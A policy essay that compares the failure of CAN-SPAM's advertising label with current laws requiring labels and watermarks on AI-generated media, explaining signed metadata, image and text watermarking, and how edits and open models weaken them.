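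The figures are much higher now. Darktrace (2026), a security company, found that 70% of the 32 million phishing emails it detected in 2025 passed DMARC. About 1.6 million of the emails used newly created domains, so most of those that passed must have come from older ones. Some of these may have come from stolen accounts, since a message from a hijacked company mailbox passes every check. The share of all phishing emails sent that pass DMARC is probably below 70%, because receivers that enforce DMARC may reject forgeries before they reach Darktrace's software.

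Cloudflare, which sells email security, reported in 2023 that 89% of unwanted messages had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46% of the 450 million emails in the company's 2026 analysis failed DMARC. The two results are hard to compare, partly because a message can pass SPF and still fail DMARC, and partly because the later sample may have included wanted mail. Neither result is evidence that senders who pass these checks are honest.

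Authentication still makes some frauds harder. A spammer cannot easily use a bank's exact address if the bank has asked receivers to reject forgeries. Receivers can also keep a record of how each domain behaves, because they know which mail really came from it. Under Google's 0.3% limit, users judge the messages and Google holds the domain responsible for their complaints. The FTC expected something similar in 2005, when it wrote of "reputation and accreditation services" that would build on authentication. A spammer can escape a bad reputation by buying a new domain, but the new domain starts without a good reputation.

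### Signing genuine photographs and recordings

Lisinska and Castro (2024) apply the FTC's reasoning to AI media in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a report published by the Center for Data Innovation and the technology-policy think tank ITIF. They argue that people who want to deceive can strip out a watermark, use a freely available model that adds none, or work from a country that requires none, so the rules would mostly mark harmless material.

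They also doubt that a label addresses the harm. A voice impersonator or a photo editor can deceive people without AI, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. Like Goldman, they think the label is too blunt, because a reader may dismiss an accurate report that is labeled "AI-generated" and trust a biased article that has no label.

Their most useful argument is that removing a warning label can do more harm than removing a label that marks content as safe. Viewers may be deceived by a harmful fake if someone removes its warning, but when safe content loses its label they lose only some reassurance, and nobody has told them anything false. Forgers also want to remove warnings, whereas newspapers want to keep proof that their photographs are genuine.

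Lisinska and Castro therefore want governments to encourage voluntary labels on all content, human or AI-made, using Content Credentials (C2PA), signed metadata that records how a file was made and edited. They would still require political campaigns to disclose when they knowingly distribute deceptive media that could harm a candidate's reputation or mislead voters, whether or not it was made with AI. That rule would also depend on campaigns being honest about their material, but a campaign is much easier to find than an anonymous account.

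Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues more strongly for signing real media at the moment of capture. Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes him as saying that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He expects platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as the imitations improve. Signing would also move much of the work from platforms like his to camera makers. He still wants platforms to label AI content clearly.

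In a camera of this kind, a protected chip signs the picture with a secret key when it is taken, so that software can detect later changes. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* names Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon among the manufacturers working on the technology. The signature authenticates the camera and the file, much as DKIM authenticates a domain and a message. It does not show that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a high-quality print of an AI image and get a valid signature unless the camera also detects that it is pointing at a flat surface.

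The main difficulty is that most genuine pictures have no signature. Cameras can't sign photographs they have already taken, and people will keep taking unsigned ones with older phones and cameras for years. Until signing is nearly universal, a viewer can learn very little from a missing signature. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and 100 are AI-generated, and that no AI picture has a capture signature.

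| Share of genuine pictures with a signature | Genuine pictures without one | AI pictures without one | Chance that an unsigned picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

When only 5% of genuine pictures are signed, a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature. Even at 90%, nearly half of the unsigned pictures are genuine, and treating them all as fake would wrong many honest photographers. But a signature that is present gives a viewer good evidence about that picture, even when few others are signed.

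The history of email suggests that signing could take a long time to spread. DMARC took more than a decade to reach somewhat more than half of the most popular domains, whose owners mostly have technical staff. Google and Yahoo were able to speed up adoption because many large senders already met most of their requirements. A social network that refused unsigned photographs today would reject most of what its users upload. It would also have to stop removing the metadata that holds the signature.

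DMARC also relies on the domain named in an email, which lets the receiver look up whether that domain authenticates its mail and what to do if the check fails. A photograph on social media usually names no source that a viewer's software could look up. If the photograph is unsigned, the viewer can't tell whether it is fake or the photographer doesn't sign, just as a mail server can't tell from a missing DKIM signature alone whether an email is forged.

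Institutions could get round this by announcing that they sign everything they publish. If a ministry did this, an unsigned picture circulating under its name would deserve suspicion, even if almost nobody else signed. Lisinska and Castro recommend that government agencies go first, and the rise from 14% to 91% in federal email suggests that agencies can move quickly under orders. Such a promise would not help a bystander who films a police shooting or an air strike on an old phone. That video may be the only record of the event, and it would look no more trustworthy than a fake.

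## The case that label laws help even when many ignore them

People who defended the "ADV" label mostly agreed with its opponents that fraudsters would ignore it. Jon Leibowitz, the FTC commissioner who dissented in 2005, thought this mattered little, because he saw the label mainly as a way to sort lawful advertising. If he was right, a label law for AI media could be worth having even if most deceptive media stays unlabelled. A second defence, of the CAN-SPAM Act as a whole, is that spammers ignored it partly because Congress designed it badly and provided no money to enforce it. If so, a better law might get more deceptive media labelled.

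### A label for sorting lawful mail

In his dissent from the Federal Trade Commission's report, Leibowitz accepted that a label would do little to reduce fraud or help investigators. He called it a "modest tool" that would let people set advertising aside to read later, judge it message by message, or delete it in bulk. He thought his colleagues had confused the Act's main purpose, fighting fraudulent mail, with the purpose of the clause calling for a study of labels.

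The debates in Congress partly support him. Senator Schumer, whose proposal was a basis for that clause, wanted the label on "all commercial email", and Senator Corzine, who introduced the amendment, spoke of all unsolicited commercial email. Neither limited it to fraud. But Corzine also expected the label to help reduce spam, so sorting lawful mail was not the only aim.

Leibowitz also pointed out that lawful marketers, including some who supported the Act's rules against fraud, had threatened to block the whole bill over the label because they worried that people would not read mail marked "ADV". This is good evidence that marketers expected readers to use the label. It is weaker evidence that the label would have helped readers, because marketers would also lose sales if people deleted offers they would have liked, as Goldman feared. Senators cited a survey in which 82% of respondents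 considered unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even when it came from a legitimate business, but also one by the Direct Marketing Association in which 37% had bought something because of such an email.

His best argument was that spam filters make a label more useful. Filters mostly remove fraudulent mail, so lawful advertising makes up a growing share of what people see. The earlier invented example shows the effect. In it, marketers send 300 messages and label 90% of them, while spammers send 700 and label 0.5%. The filter catches 5% of the marketers' mail and 95% of the spammers'.

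| | Marketers | Spammers | Total | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that arrive | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 27% |
| Messages the filter catches | 15 | 665 | 680 | 2.5% |
| Messages that reach the inbox | 285 | 35 | 320 | 80% |
| Left after the user deletes labelled mail | 29 | 35 | 64 | 0% |

With one rule, the user removes four-fifths of the advertising in the inbox, even though senders labelled only 27% of what they sent. The majority's worry also seems less serious here, because the user sees the same 35 spam messages as before, even though spam rises from 11% to 55% of the remaining advertising. The rule also removes lawful offers the user would have wanted, but someone who values those can leave it switched off.

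### Whether filters already did the job

The majority replied that people could already avoid lawful advertising they disliked by blocking particular senders, training a filter on their own mail, or accepting messages only from people in their address book, often at no extra cost. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour agreed with Leibowitz that a label could be a modest tool, and that Congress had wanted people to be able to avoid even legitimate marketing. She would have liked the report to say more about this, but she found the majority's argument persuasive and voted for the report because she thought the existing tools were acceptable.

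Those tools did not fully replace a label. Internet providers designed their filters to block spam and deliberately let approved marketers through. Users have to train a personal filter, and one that accepts only known senders will also block a job offer from a stranger. Filtering on "ADV" would have been simpler and more precise, provided that marketers used the label. The majority showed that a determined user had alternatives, but it did not show that they were as easy to use as a label.

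CAN-SPAM's own remedy, unsubscribing, had a different weakness, because many people believed it told a spammer that their address was in use. *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), an FTC report to Congress, cites an October 2003 survey in which 83% of adult computer users said they would delete or ignore unsolicited email from an unknown sender. Only 4% said they would reply or use an unsubscribe link. When the FTC tested links in over 200 spam messages in 2002, it found that most did not work, but using them did not bring more spam. A label avoids the problem because the reader can act on it without contacting the sender.

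Leibowitz's argument depends on lawful marketers using the label, and the December review contains the best evidence on whether they do. FTC staff signed up for email from 100 leading online retailers. All offered a way to opt out, 89% honoured opt-out requests, and 94% of the messages gave a postal address. An industry survey by EmailLabs had found an address in only 56% of leading marketers' messages in January 2004, the Act's first month. The two samples differ, and the earlier one may have included order confirmations and other exempt mail. Still, the rise suggests that large companies will add a line of text once the law clearly requires it. Smaller ones may be slower, since Arial found that only a third of a much wider group complied.

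The staff also looked for the advertising notice, which the filter companies had not reported checking. They judged that 97% of the retailers' messages were identifiable as advertisements, but only 19% had an explicit notice. The staff counted another 78% because they were clearly advertisements or used words such as "sale" or "offer". The Act did not require a notice in any of these messages, because the staff had asked for them. The 19% therefore included one voluntarily, and we can't infer from them how many retailers would have obeyed a rule requiring "ADV".

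### The Act's design and its enforcement

In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Coyne (2026) argues that the weaknesses of CAN-SPAM were partly political choices. Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce the Act, and gave recipients no right to sue. The Act also overrode state spam laws that were more varied and often stricter. By her count, 26 states had let recipients sue, and California and Delaware had banned unsolicited commercial email.

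Internet access providers could sue under the Act, and by September 2005 they had sued more than 100 named defendants. Coyne therefore overstates one of her points when she writes that businesses with the resources to enforce the law could not sue. Microsoft won a $7 million settlement from one spammer, and AOL won a $13 million judgment against two others. The term "access provider" was also fairly broad: in August 2005 a federal appeals court held that it covered the University of Texas, which had blocked a dating service's email to its users. But most individuals and small businesses had no remedy of their own.

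The state laws had too little time to show whether they would have worked better. Officials in six states told the Federal Trade Commission that CAN-SPAM had overridden their labelling laws before they could bring a case, which supports Coyne's complaint. California's one success was *People v. Willis*, where the court imposed the $2 million penalty and a permanent injunction. Yet Missouri's law was still in force when the state failed to serve its two sets of defendants, one of them named only as FunDetective.com. Officials in several states said their main difficulty was identifying and finding spammers, which a right to sue would not have solved.

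The December review was much more favorable to CAN-SPAM. The FTC concluded that it had been effective, because most legitimate marketers followed it and enforcers had used it in more than 50 cases. The FTC brought 20 of these, and the Justice Department, states and internet providers brought the rest.

The FTC's test was easy to pass, however. The agency counted a provision as effective if either legitimate senders had adopted it as good practice or it made enforcement easier. Some of the good practice was older than the Act. The agency declined to judge the law by the amount of spam, reasoning that filters and spammers' tactics affected that much more. *FTC* (Mark, 2005), a news report on the review, quotes Lydia Parnes, the agency's consumer-protection director, as saying it was hard to "parse out" how much credit belonged to the law and how much to technology.

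Even by this test, the advertising notice was only moderately effective. The FTC called it "somewhat effective" as a standard for legitimate marketers and "minimally helpful" in prosecutions. Only three of the agency's 20 cases alleged a missing notice, and all three also alleged false sender or routing information. Eighteen of the 20 cases alleged a missing or false postal address.

The government enforced the fixed label for sexually explicit mail more vigorously. The FTC filed its first case in January 2005, against Global Net Solutions. It obtained a freeze on the defendants' assets and later judgments of about $700,000. It filed a second case in May, against Cleverlink Trading. In July the agency announced seven more, which the Justice Department had filed at its request. Four of the seven settled for a total of $1.159 million in penalties.

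The companies in the July cases ran websites and paid other people to advertise them by email, so the FTC could sue the business that profited without first finding the senders. The four settlements also required the companies to monitor the people they paid, so the companies themselves would have to check the emails for the label.

We don't know how much these cases increased labelling. In 2005 one large internet provider examined two months of unfiltered sexually oriented mail and found the required label on 25% of it, close to the 20% in Grimes's much smaller sample from June 2004. The true compliance rate may have been higher, since mail sent with the recipient's consent needed no label. A parent who filtered on the label could have removed a quarter of this mail with a single rule, but would have needed other tools for the rest.

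Sexually oriented mail also became less common. At one large provider, it fell from 23% of email in early 2004, before the label took effect, to 6% a year later. The FTC thought prosecutions and better filters had probably both contributed, but it could not say how much.

### Would more money have found the senders?

More money would have paid for more investigators, and the reported number of defendants makes the existing effort look larger than it was. Mark reports 750 spammers in 50 cases. But according to the FTC's review, internet providers had sued more than 580 "John Does", whose names they did not know when they filed. About three quarters of the 750 may therefore have been unidentified when they were sued.

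Investigators had trouble tracing spam for technical reasons. The review cites estimates that spammers sent 60% to 80% of their mail through hijacked computers, so the trail often led to someone who didn't know their machine was sending spam. Spammers also registered their websites under false names. Coyne accepts that tracing spam was hard and that no policy would have stopped spam completely.

Other obstacles were legal. The FTC could not compel a foreign company to say who had registered a website, or share some of its evidence with foreign agencies. It also could not stop an internet provider from warning a customer about an investigation, which gave the customer time to move money abroad. The agency called these obstacles "formidable, and in some instances, insurmountable" and asked Congress for new powers in cross-border cases.

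More enforcement funding would have helped most where someone was selling a real product, because a seller has to collect payment. CAN-SPAM allowed the FTC to sue a company that had paid for illegal spam as if it had sent the spam itself. In one case against sellers of diet products in Australia, an Australian agency helped the FTC gather information and serve papers, and the court ordered $2.2 million in compensation for consumers. With more staff, the FTC could have pursued more cases like this, so Coyne is partly right.

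But by 2005 spammers were increasingly trying to steal passwords or infect computers, and those spammers sold no product that investigators could trace to them. A bigger budget would probably have improved compliance among sellers and their affiliates but persuaded few of the thieves and hackers to label anything.

### Informing audiences and stopping deception

Leibowitz's distinction matters for AI media because legislators have written labelling rules for different purposes. New York's rule on "synthetic performers" is the closest to an "ADV" label. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that since 9 June 2026 advertisers have had to "conspicuously disclose" when they use an AI-generated person in place of an actor. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The rule does not cover audio advertisements,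 AI used only to translate speech, or advertisements for films and games that themselves feature synthetic performers.

This rule is mainly about lawful advertising. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that advertisers must disclose a synthetic performer whether or not the advertisement is misleading. The rule covers only performers who are not recognisable as any real person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). A fake video of a famous investor promoting a scam therefore falls outside the rule, so the number of such scams is not evidence of whether the rule works.

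Supporters of New York's law presented it as protecting both viewers and creative workers. According to the bill's official justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, synthetic performers can make it harder to tell "fact from fiction". The governor also described the law as a way to respect the creative workforce, and Huamani reports that its biggest supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union's members could benefit if labels made companies more reluctant to replace them, even if viewers mostly ignored the labels.

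The opposition resembled what Leibowitz described. The American Association of Advertising Agencies and other advertising groups fought the bill, complaining of uncertainty and burdens on brands. As with "ADV", this suggests that lawful advertisers expected to have to obey the law. When it took effect, the president of the state's broadcasters' association, which had worried about the broad definition, said local stations were ready to comply.

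Enforcers should also find it easier to identify an advertiser than a spammer, because most advertisements name the product or company they promote. One of Coyne's complaints is therefore less serious here, though it still applies. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives individuals no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state.

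Her complaint about state laws may apply more fully. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* describes New York as the only state with a rule of this kind, although California was considering one. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to make some broadband grants depend on states repealing AI laws that the administration considers too onerous. Coyne compares this to the way Congress overrode state spam laws. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, writes that the order leaves it unclear whether federal law will override New York's rule. A single national rule would be easier for advertisers to follow, but a weak one would end the states' chance to find out what works.

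Other rules are aimed more at deception. Several states require labels on deepfakes in election advertising (Villegas Bravo, *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, 2024). The EU's deep-fake rule covers media that would falsely appear authentic, which could include a museum's reconstruction of a historical speech and a forged speech by a living politician. A label on the reconstruction informs visitors, but the rule keeps the forgery from deceiving people only if the forger complies or someone else adds a label.

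According to Villegas Bravo, a visible label warns the audience, and any label, including one that only software can read, can later serve as evidence, for example when someone defamed by a video has to prove that it is fake. She also wants labels to specify what AI made, since an AI-generated jingle in a supermarket ad matters less to most viewers than AI-generated people. That detail is useful for lawful media, whose makers have little reason to hide it, but it doesn't help against scammers who add no label.

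A single compliance rate doesn't show these differences. Suppose a law covers 1,000 AI-generated videos, of which 800 are advertisements made by known companies and 200 are made by scammers.

| | Companies' advertisements | Scams | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of videos | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labelled, first case | 760 (95%) | 0 (0%) | 760 (76%) |
| Labelled, second case | 560 (70%) | 200 (100%) | 760 (76%) |

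The compliance rate is 76% in both cases. In the first, viewers who want to know whether an advertisement uses AI nearly always find out, but the law does nothing to expose the scams. In the second, every scam has a label, but almost a third of the advertisements don't. A regulator who wanted to protect people from fraud would much prefer the second case, while an actors' union might prefer the first.

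If labelling depends on the person who publishes the video, the record of compliance with CAN-SPAM suggests that scammers will leave their videos unlabelled. Their videos would carry labels only if the AI system added the label and the scammer couldn't or wouldn't remove it.

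## The case that marking by the AI system escapes the precedent

A company that runs an image generator can have its software mark every picture before the user receives it, so marking doesn't depend on the user remembering or wanting to do it. CAN-SPAM relied on each sender to identify their own advertising, and fraudsters gained by leaving the notice out. If a law puts the duty on the provider, the low compliance rates for spam may be a poor guide to what the law will achieve.

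Providers also have different motives from spammers. A spammer profits from deception, while a provider earns money from all its users, most of whom are not trying to deceive anyone. A well-known provider has an office and bank accounts, so a regulator can find it. Marking also need not put users off. *Watermarking* (2026), by Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, reports that Google tested its text watermark, SynthID-Text, on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant drop in users' feedback.

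Providers have some reason to avoid marks, because customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI. But Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that models get worse when companies train them on AI output, which gives large developers a reason to keep that output recognisable. Even so, only 38% of the 50 image generators they examined had adequate machine-readable marks before the EU's duty applied. The argument therefore depends on what the law requires and whom it reaches.

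### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks. Deployers got no extension and have had to disclose deep fakes under Article 50(4) since August.

Article 50(2) covers text as well as images, video and audio. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, as well as some uses in criminal investigations. Article 50(4) also covers some text that deployers publish to inform the public.

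The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not define these words. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) object that a provider cannot tell from the Act alone whether a particular watermark is good enough. They also read Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can understand, although its text requires only a mark that software can read.

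In its voluntary code of practice, final since 10 June 2026, the European Commission asks signatories to combine signed metadata with a watermark, because no single technique meets all four criteria for every kind of media. For ordinary text, which can't reliably carry metadata, a watermark is enough, and signatories must add one to texts longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. If they succeed, one company's software should be able to find another's watermark.

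Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so a regulator can still find a signatory in breach. Delbianco and colleagues explain that a company that hasn't signed must justify its own methods, and may have to compare them with the code point by point and answer more requests from regulators.

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 deal mainly with scope. They explain how Article 50(2) applies to source code, to output that only other machines receive, and to some industrial uses. They are an official interpretation and do not change the law.

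### California, China and the U.S. Congress

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote it within two months. At first it applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. They had to put a hidden mark in every image, video and audio clip, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

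The amendment SB 1000 took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it removed the user threshold and the duty to offer a visible label. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use, with a few exceptions. The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. SB 1000 also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The marking duty does not cover text.

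Technology companies resisted this much less than marketers had resisted "ADV". *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, lists no opponents of SB 1000, and the industry group TechNet offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. One likely reason is that a hidden mark doesn't put off a provider's customers or their audiences, whereas marketers feared that "ADV" would put people off.

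When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation for each day it continued. If a court treated an unmarked generator as one violation, a year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford. The total would be far higher if the court counted each picture as a separate violation.

China's rules are older and place duties on more parties. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a mark in the file's metadata and add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers what they find, and users who post AI media must declare it. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must tell the user that the labelling duty is now theirs and keep a record of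 the request for at least six months.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) on 24 June 2026. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A House bill with a similar aim, listed in Congress Docket's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), has also only reached committee. At the state level, Utah already has marking rules like California's, and Washington State's take effect in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026).

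The U.S. Senate bill would require providers to embed a visible label and a machine-readable mark. It covers images, video and audio, but only where AI has materially changed the meaning and a reasonable person would think the result was made without AI. A provider can't easily judge that for each image, so a cautious one would probably label everything. The bill would also ban the sale of tools for removing marks and punish people who knowingly distribute unmarked AI media for profit. Damages could reach $25,000 per violation.

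| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Provider's machine-readable mark | Visible label | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026; extra time for older systems ended on 2 December | Required | Deployers must disclose deep fakes and some text | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | In force since 2 August 2026; amended on 30 September | Required | Providers no longer have to offer one | No |
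| China's labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | Required | Required from providers where content could mislead; platforms add notices | Yes |
| U.S. AI Labeling Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Would be required | Would be required from providers | No |

### How signed metadata works

Content Credentials (C2PA) attach a signed record to a media file. After a provider's software makes a picture, it first calculates a hash, a short string of digits that depends on every part of the data. In the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long regardless of file size. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data gets the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

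Next, the software writes a record that contains the hash and facts about the picture, such as which AI system made it and when. It signs the record by calculating a signature from the record and a private key, a secret number that only the provider holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. The provider also attaches a certificate, in which an organisation that viewers' software trusts confirms that the public key belongs to the provider.

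To verify the picture, the viewer's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, somebody has changed the picture since the provider signed it. The software then uses the public key to check the signature, and this check fails if anybody has altered the record. Finally, it checks that the certificate comes from an organisation on its list. If all three checks succeed, the viewer knows that the holder of the provider's key vouched for this record and this picture.

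The record is stored in the file next to the picture, so it can be removed without changing how the picture looks. Social networks that strip metadata do so to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping a copy of the record and adding a watermark to the picture that points to that copy.

### How an image watermark works

A watermark changes the picture itself. In the simplest kind, the software alters the last binary digit of some pixels' brightness values. This makes each of those pixels at most one step brighter or darker on a scale of 256, which nobody would notice. A program that has the pixels' locations can read the digits back. The mark is fragile because saving the picture in a compressed format can change those digits.

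Stronger methods spread the mark over the whole picture. In a simplified example, a provider has a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each of a million pixels. The provider's software makes each +1 pixel one step brighter and each −1 pixel one step darker.

To read the mark, the detector takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, multiplies it by that pixel's number in the pattern, and averages the million results. In an unmarked picture, the bright and dark areas are unrelated to the pattern, so the positive and negative results nearly cancel and the average is close to 0. In a marked picture, every pixel has moved one step in the direction of its number, so the average is close to 1. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps across the picture, chance moves the average by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. So although the mark can't be detected from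 any single pixel, the average over all of them is about 20 times what chance would usually produce.

The same calculation shows why such a mark can survive some damage. If compression halved its strength, the average would fall to about 0.5, still ten times the usual chance variation. Cropping or resizing can do more harm in this simple scheme, because the detector can no longer match each pixel to its number. Practical systems use more elaborate patterns to cope with this. Some developers train one neural network to embed the mark and another to read it. In diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually refining random noise, the provider can instead put a pattern into the initial noise.

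Detecting a watermark requires the secret pattern, or a program that contains it, so if a company keeps its detector private, nobody else can read its watermark. This is why the EU's code and California's law both require access to a tool for checking.

### How a text watermark works

An AI system can mark text through its choice of words, because a language model usually has several reasonable options for the next word. Before each choice, the software combines the last few words with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into "marked" and "unmarked" words, in a way that looks random and changes at every step. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a marked word. A reader sees normal text, but a detector with the key can reconstruct each division and count the marked words.

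The detector compares this count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words or word pieces in the text, g is the number of them that are marked, and γ is the share expected to be marked by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the marked count exceeds the expected number, and the bottom is how much that count typically varies by chance.

Suppose half the vocabulary is marked at each step, so γ = 0.5, and the detector finds 130 marked words in a text of 200. Chance would give about 100, with a typical variation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The surplus of 30 gives z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. If each word had an independent one-in-two chance of being marked, about one in 75,000 texts without the watermark would score this high.

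Short texts provide much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 words are marked, the share is the same 65%, but z is only 1.9. About one unmarked text in 25 would score at least that high by chance, so a teacher who relied on that score would soon accuse an innocent pupil.

The mark is also weak where the model has little choice. If a user asks for the capital of France, the software can't replace "Paris" with a marked word without giving a wrong answer. For one layer of the SynthID-Text method, Delbianco and colleagues give the chance that a word is marked as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two independent picks by the model would be the same word. When C is 0.4, the chance is 65%, as in the example. When only one next word is possible, C is 1 and the chance falls to 50%, the same as in unmarked text.

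Changing a word can also damage the marks on the words after it, because each word's mark depends on the words before it. If the division depends on the previous four words, changing one word can spoil the evidence from five positions, its own and the next four. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces a share δ of the words at random, and each division depends on the previous h words, a share (1 − δ)^(h+1) of the evidence survives.

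| Words replaced | Share of the evidence that survives (h = 4) | Expected marked words out of 200 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 130 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 59% | 118 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 33% | 110 | 1.4 |

So an ordinary edit that replaces one word in five could leave a 200-word text almost indistinguishable from an unmarked one. Simulations by the same researchers suggest that edited texts near the EU code's 200-token minimum may be too short for a firm conclusion. The code allows for this by letting providers restrict access to text detectors that might mislead people, provided verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them.

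Text that people and AI write together is also hard to mark. Schmitt and colleagues describe fact-checkers who repeatedly revise an AI draft and send it back to the AI. After several rounds, it may be impossible to separate the AI's sentences from their own, and there is no common format for recording mixed authorship.

Every kind of mark can fail through normal handling or deliberate attack. People can also forge marks, for instance to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Researchers have proved that, under broad assumptions about an attacker's abilities, an attacker can remove any watermark while preserving the quality of the media. But a mark can still be useful if most users never try to remove it.

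### Models that anyone can download

Openly released models are a more serious problem for the argument than weak watermarks. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model privately. If the developer's code adds the watermark as a separate step after the picture is finished, a user can leave that step out. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish image models, include watermarking with some of them. Meta has worked with other researchers on building the mark into the generation process, which could make it harder to leave out.

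Article 50 does not require a developer who publishes only a model to mark what it generates, so when a forger downloads one and runs it at home, there may be no provider to add a mark.

From 1 January 2027, California will bar websites from knowingly offering downloads of generative AI systems that fail to embed the required marks. Under SB 1000, this covers sites that offer model weights. Regulating these sites is sensible because a few popular ones host many of the open models people use. But Morgan Lewis, writing before SB 1000 passed, does not include hosting sites among the parties that face the $5,000 daily penalty, so it is unclear what a site would risk by ignoring the rule. The rule also cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

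A provider that licenses its system to another company must tell the licensee about the law. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee who gets a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. This could work well between two established businesses, but it will do little about an anonymous person who downloads a free model, because the provider has no duty to monitor licensees and may never learn that this person exists.

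### Small and foreign providers

The claim that regulators have only a few companies to watch was more accurate under California's original law, which had a threshold of a million monthly users. Without the threshold, the law covers both Google and a student who puts a small image generator online. This closes a gap that a determined forger could have used, but it also makes the regulated parties much more numerous and harder to count.

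Many small apps, however, send the user's request to a large company's model and display the result. If the large company marks the picture before sending it back, the app's owner complies by leaving the mark alone. Even if thousands of apps are regulated, then, far fewer companies have to build the marking software. Senders covered by CAN-SPAM couldn't rely on a supplier in this way, because no supplier wrote their advertisements for them.

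Some small providers have motives much closer to a spammer's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes websites that turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images, often using open models. People visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first six months of 2024. The owners make money from the abuse and have little reason to add a mark that would help a victim prove an image is fake.

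Foreign providers may be as hard to reach as foreign spammers were, even though the law covers them. The EU's rules apply to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems, and California's apply to any system the public there can use. Regulators have more influence over a foreign provider that wants to sell subscriptions openly, because it needs customers, payment companies and often an app store. China, for example, requires app stores to check an AI app's labelling before listing it. Regulators have little influence over a free tool on an anonymous foreign website.

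### Whether the non-compliance moves or shrinks

A law can get every large provider to mark its output and still leave many deceptive pictures unmarked, if the people who make them switch to other tools. Suppose forgers make 1,000 deceptive pictures a month, at first 800 with commercial services and 200 with downloaded models that add no mark. If the law then gets all the commercial services to mark everything, those 200 pictures stay unmarked, and so do any that forgers start making with downloaded models instead.

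| How forgers respond | Pictures from services that mark | Pictures from other tools | Share marked when made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| A quarter of the services' forgers switch | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Three-quarters switch | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The commercial services' compliance rate is 100% in every row, so a regulator who measured only that rate would miss the difference between the first row and the last. But even in the last row, one in five deceptive pictures starts out with a mark, whereas none did before.

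Forgers who plan more are probably more likely to switch to a tool that doesn't mark its output. Someone who makes a fake picture of a flood on a phone and posts it for attention may not know that it carries a mark, or may not care. A gang that imitates a company director's voice to steal money has a strong reason to find a tool that leaves no mark. Automatic marking should therefore reduce unmarked media most among casual users, because leaving a picture unlabelled used to take them no effort and now would. It may have little effect on organised fraud.

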